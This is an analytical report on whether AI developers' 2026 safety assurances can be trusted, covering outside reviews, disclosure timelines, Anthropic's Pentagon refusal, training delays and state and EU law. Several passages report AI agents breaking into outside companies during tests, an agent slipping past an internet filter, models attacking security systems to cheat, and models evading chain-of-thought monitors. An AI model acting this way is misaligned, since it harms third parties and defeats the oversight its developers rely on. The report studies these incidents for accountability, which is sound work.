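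In its February Risk Report, Anthropic also rated the risk from models automating research as very low. An outside review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, said, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". This was a criticism of Anthropic's argument and did not show that the risk was high.

METR's later review of the misalignment rating had tighter limits. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. They disclosed both restrictions and said that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they had not changed any conclusions.

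A developer can also keep concluding that its models are safe after the evidence it first relied on stops supporting that conclusion. Anthropic used to test its models on a set of research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not greatly speed up AI research. Opus 5 beat the human thresholds on all but two. Anthropic accepted that the tasks no longer showed that the model was below the company's danger threshold, but still concluded that it was. It relied instead on its researchers' experience of using the model and on internal measurements that it publishes only in part.

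Anthropic's shift from task scores to its own impressions was reasonable, because a model can pass the tasks and still be unable to replace a researcher. But outsiders could follow the scores more easily. The company also narrowed its threshold for new biological weapons, which now covers only models that could substitute for scarce human experts. Readers therefore can't tell from a statement that Opus 5 is below this threshold whether it would have been below the old one.

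### "Our most aligned model to date"

In July Anthropic called Opus 5 "our most aligned model to date" on its automated behavioural audit, and on 1 September OpenAI used the same words about Astra. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any model so far. If a developer releases only models that do better on its tests than the last one, every new model will earn this description, and readers learn nothing from it beyond the fact that the model was released.

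The same developers also published less flattering results. Anthropic reported in the Opus 5.5 system card that, in agent tests without production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. On the day it released Astra, OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's "monitorability has decreased". OpenAI scans a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, for signs of misbehaviour. Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

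Two days earlier, OpenAI had listed chain-of-thought monitoring among Astra's protections without mentioning this weakness, though it had promised more detail at launch. The later admission is better evidence of candour than the claim about alignment, because a developer interested only in sales would have preferred to leave the weakness out.

### Break-ins during testing

In the White House commitments of 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta promised to have their models tested for dangerous behaviour. In 2026 some of those tests caused damage when AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) got into the systems of companies that had no part in the testing. Most of the disclosure dates below come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The other July dates for the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's technical report on the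 incident, published in August 2026, and from Fortune's coverage.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When the public heard | Was disclosure unprompted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July for the break-in, 21 July for OpenAI's part in it | Partly, since the victim had already reported the break-in |
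| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | During tests dating back to April | Anthropic, as far as is known | Unclear, but by 30 July | 30 July | Yes, after events at OpenAI led it to search |
| Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online | Unclear | Apparently Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing it | Unclear | 4 August | The institute disclosed it |
| Meta's Muse broke into a company | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, but by 5 August | 5 August | Unclear |
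| Google's Gemini broke into three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | 18 September | No, the Wall Street Journal had asked about it |

Outsiders may also notice an attack without being able to tell who was responsible. On 28 September the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. The tactics resembled those of agents that Transluce had linked to OpenAI, but the lab did not "confidently attribute" the attempts to the company.

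These incidents do not directly contradict companies' assurances about released products. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), for example, explains that the company had deliberately turned off its cyber safeguards for the tests. OpenAI has argued, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. This may be correct, but OpenAI applied those safeguards only to its products, so they did not protect Hugging Face. Assurances about a release do not cover the harm that a model can do before release.

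The incidents also exposed gaps in what developers had tested for. OpenAI later built a test that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests. OpenAI was already selling Sol and measured this tendency only after the attack. Astra never tried it, which is encouraging, although a model that recognised it was being tested would have produced the same result.

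Anthropic's statements in August are harder to reconcile. On 14 August it raised its risk rating. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that at about the same time, Anthropic was insisting its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. On 31 August it wrote that the incidents reflected "a failure of operational security" and two problems with how its models behave. Anthropic may have believed in mid-August that it had already fixed the worst of these problems. But it had known about the break-ins for at least two weeks by then, so their discovery cannot explain why its tone changed at the end of the month.

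### Concealing a problem or not knowing about it

When an assurance turns out to be wrong, the developer may have hidden what it knew or may not have known. The best evidence of which happened is the date it found out. Google disclosed its May break-ins about four months later. A legal duty to report would have helped if Google learned of them in May and stayed silent all summer. But if it didn't learn of them until September, its monitoring had failed, and a reporting duty would have achieved little without better monitoring.

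Anthropic appears not to have known about its three break-ins until it found them by reviewing about 141,000 test runs. Checking a random 1 percent of the runs would have given it only about a 3 percent chance of finding any of the three. For a 95 percent chance, it would have had to check about 63 percent. An honest company could therefore have run spot checks, found nothing and reassured the public. thezvi is less forgiving and asks why anybody should trust Anthropic to notice a serious problem when it missed these until another company's accident prompted it to look.

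Another case at Anthropic involved both ignorance and delay. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people who used these platforms, but Anthropic conceded that many vendors could not have screened out even relatively unskilled attackers. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logs.

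Anthropic had therefore not kept its promise to protect Opus 4 as fully as outsiders believed. It learned of the gap in April, but the public did not hear about it until 14 August. On 24 July, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers among its protections in the Opus 5 system card and called the remaining catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "low but still not negligible". That assessment may have been accurate by then, but readers could not have known that the same kind of protection had recently failed for eleven months.

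Anthropic may have spent some of the delay checking whether anyone had exploited the disabled filters. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), reports that Anthropic used another of its models to screen the conversations. The model flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. The company closely examined 62 and found no clear malicious use. It acknowledged that the discovery made other, undiscovered problems more likely.

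Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the Risk Report, with access to internal documents. The model wrote that the report was mostly candid, but that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified, and it criticized the omission of the most informative incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. Readers learned from the review that the report had left out something important, though a review by a company's own product is no substitute for an independent one.

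A developer that searches hard for problems and publishes what it finds can look worse than one that never searches. A short list of known incidents is therefore not evidence of safety until outsiders know how thoroughly the developer looked. After reading the report, thezvi had a somewhat better opinion of Anthropic because the company had disclosed alarming facts it could have withheld.

### Why nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio

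The held-back releases show that at least two developers do not call every model safe regardless of what they find. To know how far to trust a developer's assurance, a listener also needs to know how many unsafe models the developer has called safe. Suppose two developers have each tested 20 models, restricted 4 and called the other 16 safe, and that all 4 restricted models really were unsafe.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
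|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models among the 20 | 5 | 12 |
| Unsafe models it restricted | 4 | 4 |
| Unsafe models it called safe | 1 | 8 |
| Safe models it called safe | 15 | 8 |
| Share of its assurances that were correct | 94 percent | 50 percent |
| Likelihood ratio of an assurance | 5 | 1.5 |

The public would see the same record from both developers, with 16 assurances and 4 restrictions. They differ in how many unsafe models they called safe, and the public learns of these only if something goes wrong and somebody notices. Even then, one failure is little evidence of the total. Restraint at OpenAI and Anthropic also doesn't show how often Google or Meta would call an unsafe model safe.

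Developers could narrow this uncertainty by running each new safety test on their older models and publishing all the results. OpenAI did this once when it gave Sol the test it had designed after the Hugging Face attack. If developers did it routinely, outsiders could count how often a model that had passed earlier tests failed a later one. The count would miss any danger that no test has yet detected, but it would be a better guide than the number of releases a company has delayed.

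### Are warnings a form of advertising?

The examples of restraint would be weaker evidence if developers profited from sounding alarmed. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model about nine months later and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

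The suspicion is understandable for Astra too, because customers can also take a warning that a model can break into well-protected systems as a sign that it is very good at computing. OpenAI launched Astra with the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the slogan alongside the "Critical" rating. Limiting the strongest abilities to a few trusted testers may also make a product seem more desirable.

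But a wish to advertise would explain only some of the warnings. A company might promote its model by calling it dangerously powerful, but it would not promote it by announcing that the model misreports its own work, has become harder to monitor or ran for months without its safety filters. OpenAI and Anthropic published news of this kind in 2026. Outsiders can also check some of the flattering claims. OpenAI said that Astra had found two previously unknown software flaws during one test and that the company was reporting them to the software's maintainers, who can check whether the flaws are real.

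Warnings can also reduce a company's sales. OpenAI told customers that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It also earns nothing from GPT-6.1 Astra while the model is unreleased.

Public statements about safety can also bring legal trouble. In late September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. His lawyers argued that OpenAI concedes that its service "poses an existential risk", according to thezvi, who was unsure whether the case had merit. "Stop calling it safe," Uthmeier said in a video. He was using the company's warnings as evidence against its assurances, which gives developers a reason to word future warnings more cautiously.

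However, a developer does not always risk much by giving a warning that could lead to regulation. OpenAI responded that it was open to working with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". A large developer may be able to accept rules that also bind its competitors, and may even prefer them if smaller firms would find them harder to meet. A court order against OpenAI alone would hurt it far more. A warning is therefore more convincing when the developer expects to bear the consequences alone.

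## Promises that cost something: Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms and the delays of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to drop two limits on the American military's use of Claude. The military could not use Claude for mass surveillance of people inside the United States or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. By refusing, Anthropic risked consequences that its competitors would not share.

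### The demand and the refusal

Anthropic had won a defence contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the military was using Claude on its classified networks. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Officials said they had no plans for mass surveillance or for weapons without human oversight, but they objected to letting a private supplier decide which lawful missions the armed forces could conduct.

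Anthropic accepted military use in general, including use involving lethal weapons. Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons by themselves. He also pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, which AI could assemble into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A contract that allowed every lawful use would therefore have allowed some of the surveillance Anthropic wanted to rule out.

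Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would cancel the contract and label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation intended for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Amodei replied on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day.

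Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the order and the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, so Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts while that case went on. By September, relations with the White House had recovered enough for Trump to sign the Accord with Anthropic and five other companies.

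### What Anthropic stood to lose

Government contracts brought in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* puts the company's total revenue at $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. One percent of the 2025 figure is $46 million, which the company could easily have done without.

The designation put much more at risk. Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, both do business with the military. Anthropic replied that the law let the Pentagon restrict Claude's use only in Pentagon contracts, but its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

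He had a reason to give a high figure, since the company had to show serious harm to win an injunction. But if Anthropic had thought in February that it had even a 10 percent chance of losing $3 billion, its expected loss would have been $300 million, more than six times what it could have earned from all its government work the year before.

Anthropic's revenue for nine months of 2026 was seven times its revenue for all of 2025. Nobody knows how much faster it would have grown without the dispute, and the injunction limited the damage. But the strength of the refusal as a signal depends on what Anthropic expected to lose when it refused, and by then it knew about both threats.

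### How customers and rivals' staff responded

Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store on 28 February. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the night before, and the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 percent in a day. Few people uninstall an app on a normal day, so even a fourfold rise may have involved only a small share of ChatGPT's users.

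The response from competitors' employees is better evidence that informed people took the refusal seriously. By 27 February more than 300 people at Google and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed an open letter urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands. In March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Anthropic in a court filing. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. These employees had little to gain by helping a competitor, and some risked their standing at work.

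Anthropic could hardly have counted on benefiting from its refusal, because the government had never publicly used this designation against an American company. Even a company that cared nothing about surveillance might have refused if it had expected to gain customers by doing so. Anthropic's competitors had the same opportunity to refuse, but xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's wording and OpenAI signed within hours of the deadline.

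OpenAI's position was closer to Anthropic's than the timing suggests. It said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it accepted "all lawful purposes" and relied on existing law and its own technical safeguards to enforce those limits. Altman later admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance. Signing the deal shows that OpenAI would accept a weaker guarantee than Anthropic wanted, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had no limits.

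The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic will take a large commercial risk to keep a public limit on how customers use its models. It is much weaker evidence about how the company will train and release its models. In the same week, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic could keep its limits on military use by declining to sign, whatever its rivals did, whereas a pause would have let those rivals overtake it. A company that keeps one kind of promise may therefore not keep the other.

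### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks that summer after its agents attacked Hugging Face. As it explained in *Path to Astra*, the pause covered reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. (Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.) OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

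On 20 September, during another training run, an agent got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. OpenAI also said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tool use, according to the Press Trust of India (September 2026). The Associated Press (September 2026) instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

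These pauses delayed OpenAI when its competitors were close behind. But a careless developer would also want to stop agents that kept getting into other people's systems, if only to avoid lawsuits and a government order. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI is careful than they would have been if it had stopped before anything went wrong. Outsiders also had to take OpenAI's word that training had stopped, and the condition for restarting in September was the company's own confidence.

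### The pledge to let evaluators in

Eight days before the September incident, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had proposed a way for outsiders to check such claims. Each developer would give a team of embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished models. Amodei called this the key step in making it possible to verify any promise to slow down, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others.

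Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, which was worth more than general support for a slowdown because people could later check whether the company had done it. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Google DeepMind also supported the call for a slowdown, while Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

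Anthropic began to keep its pledge within five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started work under the new arrangement. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what Anthropic removed.

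Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic apparently became more flexible during the negotiations, at least with METR.

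thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called the pledge excellent but wrote that it had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because neither company was giving evaluators everything an employee could see. That is a fair description of the shortfall. Still, Anthropic delivered most of what it had promised to METR, and did so quickly, which compares well with OpenAI's promise of compute in 2023.

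Two weaknesses remain. Each company chooses its own evaluators, as the factories in Gujarat once chose their auditors, although METR at least doesn't accept payment for its work. The team is also very small. The security specialist Jacob Krell objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic's search for break-ins that summer covered about 141,000 test runs. If six people each read 200 a day, reading them all would take more than 23 working weeks.

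### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR published its first detailed findings from inside Anthropic on 5 November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that they came from a separate review that had begun before the pledge. METR kept the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time researchers inside the company for eleven weeks and interviewed staff about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

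METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had reported that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and an individual's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

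The review also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

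The public statement was therefore defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers the wrong impression. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. No outsider could have found this without access to the private report.

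Because of Anthropic's redactions, the public still has to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic also didn't obviously lose anything by allowing the main finding to appear two weeks before it sold shares to the public. People worried about safety were alarmed that the company was improving its models twice as fast, but an investor could have seen that as good news.

Anthropic did not stop training models in response to Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, but he had not promised that it would. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models whose training runs finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October. The essay committed the company to evaluators and left the slowdown itself to agreements among companies and governments.

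### The delay announced on 30 November

Anthropic went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It delayed the start of its next generation of models' pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier capabilities work to alignment, security and other safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

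Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained, more capable model to help build its successors, so that researchers can examine it first. Sambad English describes the wait as an experiment and notes that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days as an initial legal requirement. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the shorter period, which fits its view that it should not accept heavy burdens alone.

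| Measure | What triggers or ends it | Position in early December | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | A standing commitment | METR's team at work, others with less access | The public, through what METR publishes |
| Later start to pretraining | January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress | Under way, by Anthropic's account | Employees, and METR if its access covers training plans |
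| Staff moved to safety work | No stated end | Under way, by Anthropic's account | Employees, and METR's team |
| 14-day wait | A new model that advances Anthropic's capabilities | Announced as an experiment | Employees, and METR's team |
| Some advanced models held back from general release | Anthropic's own safety and security standards | In force, by Anthropic's account | Employees, and METR if it can see the decisions |

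The public can't confirm four of these five measures without help from someone inside. METR could make the delay much more credible by reporting when Anthropic had planned internally to do the pretraining before it announced the delay, and whether the chips and data would have been ready. It could also report whether the 100 employees had changed their work or were still spending most of their time on the old projects.

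### Was the delay a costly signal?

Amodei described Anthropic's restraint as costly, but a CNN report carried by Scripps News connects his phrase "costly delays" with setbacks in launching models inside the company and to customers. He called the six-week delay to pretraining "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. If the nearest competitor is three months behind, six weeks is almost half of Anthropic's lead.

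The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic kept improving its models. Smaller research projects continued, and on 9 November it announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to METR's figures, Anthropic had also made about two years of progress, at its old rate, in a single year. At the new rate, even a complete six-week halt would lose only about 12 weeks of progress at the old rate, less than a quarter of the extra year it had gained.

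The delay identifies a careful developer only if a careless one would have lost by delaying. Suppose the delay costs any developer 40 in lost sales, and a reputation for caution is worth 15. A careful developer also values the reduction in risk at 30, so it gains 5 by waiting. A careless developer places no value on reducing the risk, so it would lose 25 by waiting and goes ahead instead.

Now suppose some of the chips will not arrive until January, and waiting costs only 10. The careless developer gains 5 by delaying, so it announces a delay too. The public sees the same six-week delay in both cases.

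Part of the purpose of Anthropic's delay is to protect the model weights from theft. The weights are among the company's most valuable property, so even a developer that cared nothing for the public would want to guard them. thezvi observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by pressures that aren't obvious from outside.

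Other features of the delay are harder to explain that way. Amodei said it was not a response to an incident or a credible concern that there had been one, whereas OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. A company that was only waiting for chips would not have needed to move 100 of its capabilities staff to other projects. On balance, the delay is some evidence of care, but weaker evidence than the refusal in February, when outsiders could see both the threat and what competitors did. It would become much stronger evidence if Anthropic extended the delay in January while a competitor was moving ahead.

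### Why one day's share price cannot settle it

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, from $91.88 to $106.45. The company was worth more than $2 trillion at its opening price of $111.50 on 19 November (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), so the rise of $14.57 a share added at least $260 billion to its value. That seems too large to have had much to do with the delay, so the rise is weak evidence that the delay cost the company nothing.

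MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, or about $9 billion every six weeks. If investors had expected the delay to cost Anthropic six weeks of its entire revenue, they would have had reason to mark the shares down by about 0.6 percent. Nobody could detect an effect that small in this stock, whose price had ranged from $73.85 to $115.10 since the flotation, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026).

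The shares had also been rising before the essay appeared. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) cites CNBC's observation that Monday brought a second consecutive double-digit gain. Several cybersecurity companies rose 8 to 12 percent that Monday, an analyst raised hopes for Anthropic's revenue, and index funds were preparing to buy the stock. MarketBeat listed the delay as neutral news in one notice and negative news in another.

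An event study like those of the bank stress tests could try to remove such influences, but it requires a history of the share's movements. Anthropic's stock had closed only six times before that Monday, which gives five daily changes. The delay may have helped the shares rise, or it may have limited a rise that would otherwise have been 17 percent.

Better data would not show whether Anthropic was careful, either. If investors do reward a company for slowing down, a careless developer can slow down and get the same reward. A delay is then weaker evidence of care than it would be if investors punished it.

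### Public trust

Polls suggest that most Americans already distrusted the AI industry as a whole. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, 59 percent of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among the AI experts Pew surveyed, 55 percent felt the same way, so the distrust can't be due only to ignorance of the technology. The public was no more confident in the government, and 62 percent doubted that it would regulate AI effectively.

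Trust had been rising a little from a low level. Gallup and Bentley University found in 2025 that 31 percent of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, up from 21 percent two years earlier. The question covers every business that uses AI, so it is only a rough guide to opinion about developers.

All these surveys predate the break-ins and delays of 2026, and their questions were about companies as a group. People who distrust all developers equally will give little credit to a careful one that makes a sacrifice. The surge in Claude downloads in February suggests that some consumers do distinguish between companies when a dispute is simple and prominent. They have much less basis for doing so when a company changes the date of a training run.

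### "We would stop" and promises with a trigger

Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to doubt that it could build AI safely. Making this promise requires almost no sacrifice, and a careless developer could make it as easily as a careful one. thezvi points out that Amodei did not explain how he would find out that he was wrong. The people who would have to change their minds also lead a company that was worth more than a trillion dollars, and it would lose much of that value if they did.

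A stated trigger lets people argue from measurements and a published rule, which they can't do when the question is whether a company's leaders have privately lost confidence. The argument over Anthropic's research speed is an example. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for models that dramatically accelerate AI research, so METR's staff could compare the company's internal figures with its published rule. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. If Anthropic disagrees, it has to dispute the measurements or the meaning of the rule.

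OpenAI's "Critical" level also worked as a trigger, because the company had to explain publicly why it was still releasing GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic could give "we would stop" some of the same force by naming a finding that would count against its belief. For example, it could promise to halt training for three months if its embedded evaluators reported that a model had evaded monitoring outside a test.

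A company acting alone has a reason to set such a trigger too high, because it would fall behind its competitors if it stopped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers share thresholds. If every leading developer had to respond at the same point, a careful company would lose less ground by keeping its word. Amodei wants something similar in law, with regulators able to block the training or release of a model that passes a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

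The developers would also have to agree on how to measure acceleration against the threshold and who would apply it. METR put Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9 times when it used only the company's own models and at 1.4 times when it included models from other developers. With a shared threshold of 1.5, Anthropic would have had to act under the first calculation but not the second.

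## Promises with legal force: state law, European rules and share prospectuses

Amodei wants regulators to be able to stop a dangerous model, but the first American law on the subject leaves that decision to the developer. The law, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), requires developers to publish their own safety rules, follow them and describe them truthfully.

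Such a law can make a promise more credible by adding a fine to the damage a developer's reputation would suffer if it broke the promise. It can also make a breach harder to hide, because officials can demand documents that customers and journalists never see.

### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and update it at least once a year. They must also publish a safety report before releasing a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.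 The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

The company must also do what its framework says. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. Only the attorney general can seek these fines, but employees can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

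Developers still choose most of what they promise. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, as saying the law basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The 30-day rule also appears to let a developer loosen one of its own safety rules, release a model under the looser version and publish the change up to a month later.

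### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers an accepted way to meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter must maintain a safety framework and, as Zhu notes, send each update to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also define measurable levels of risk, including at least one the model has not yet reached. The AI Office sees the full framework, but companies can publish a summary instead, so the regulator can check these promises better than the public can.

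Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaching the Act rather than the Code, so a developer that refuses to sign the Code still has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. It had signed both earlier government pledges, and in 2026 it signed the White House Accord. Meta's objection may have been sincere, since the Code is far more detailed than any of those pledges. But its choices show that a company's willingness to sign a pledge that carries no penalties does not reliably predict what it will accept from a regulator.

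New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed its own law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California went first, and Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that how the state implements its law will influence AI policy around the world.

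Developers also have to obey older laws against misleading consumers and investors.

| Law | Who can bring a case | What the company could pay |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
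| California's Unfair Competition Law | The state attorney general, among others | Up to $2,500 per violation, and possibly its profits from the misconduct |
| Federal securities law | Investors who bought the shares | The investors' losses |

The fines under SB 53 are small for companies of this size. At its October revenue rate of $81 billion a year, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes. The maximum European fine depends on the previous year's turnover. For Anthropic it would be about $138 million in 2026 and at least $1 billion in 2027.

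Suppose keeping a promise would delay a release and cost a developer $50 million. The developer would rather pay a single $1 million fine, even if it were certain to be caught. If the fine were $1 billion, it would keep the promise if it saw more than a 5 percent chance of having to pay. SB 53 can still deter such a developer if a court finds many violations, or if the developer fears the investigation more than the fine.

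### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), the company was already treating its recent models as "High" risk in biology, and this was the first it also treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity.

The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's framework, the new rating required the company to add safeguards against a model that deceives its makers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. OpenAI did not appear to have added them. If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law.

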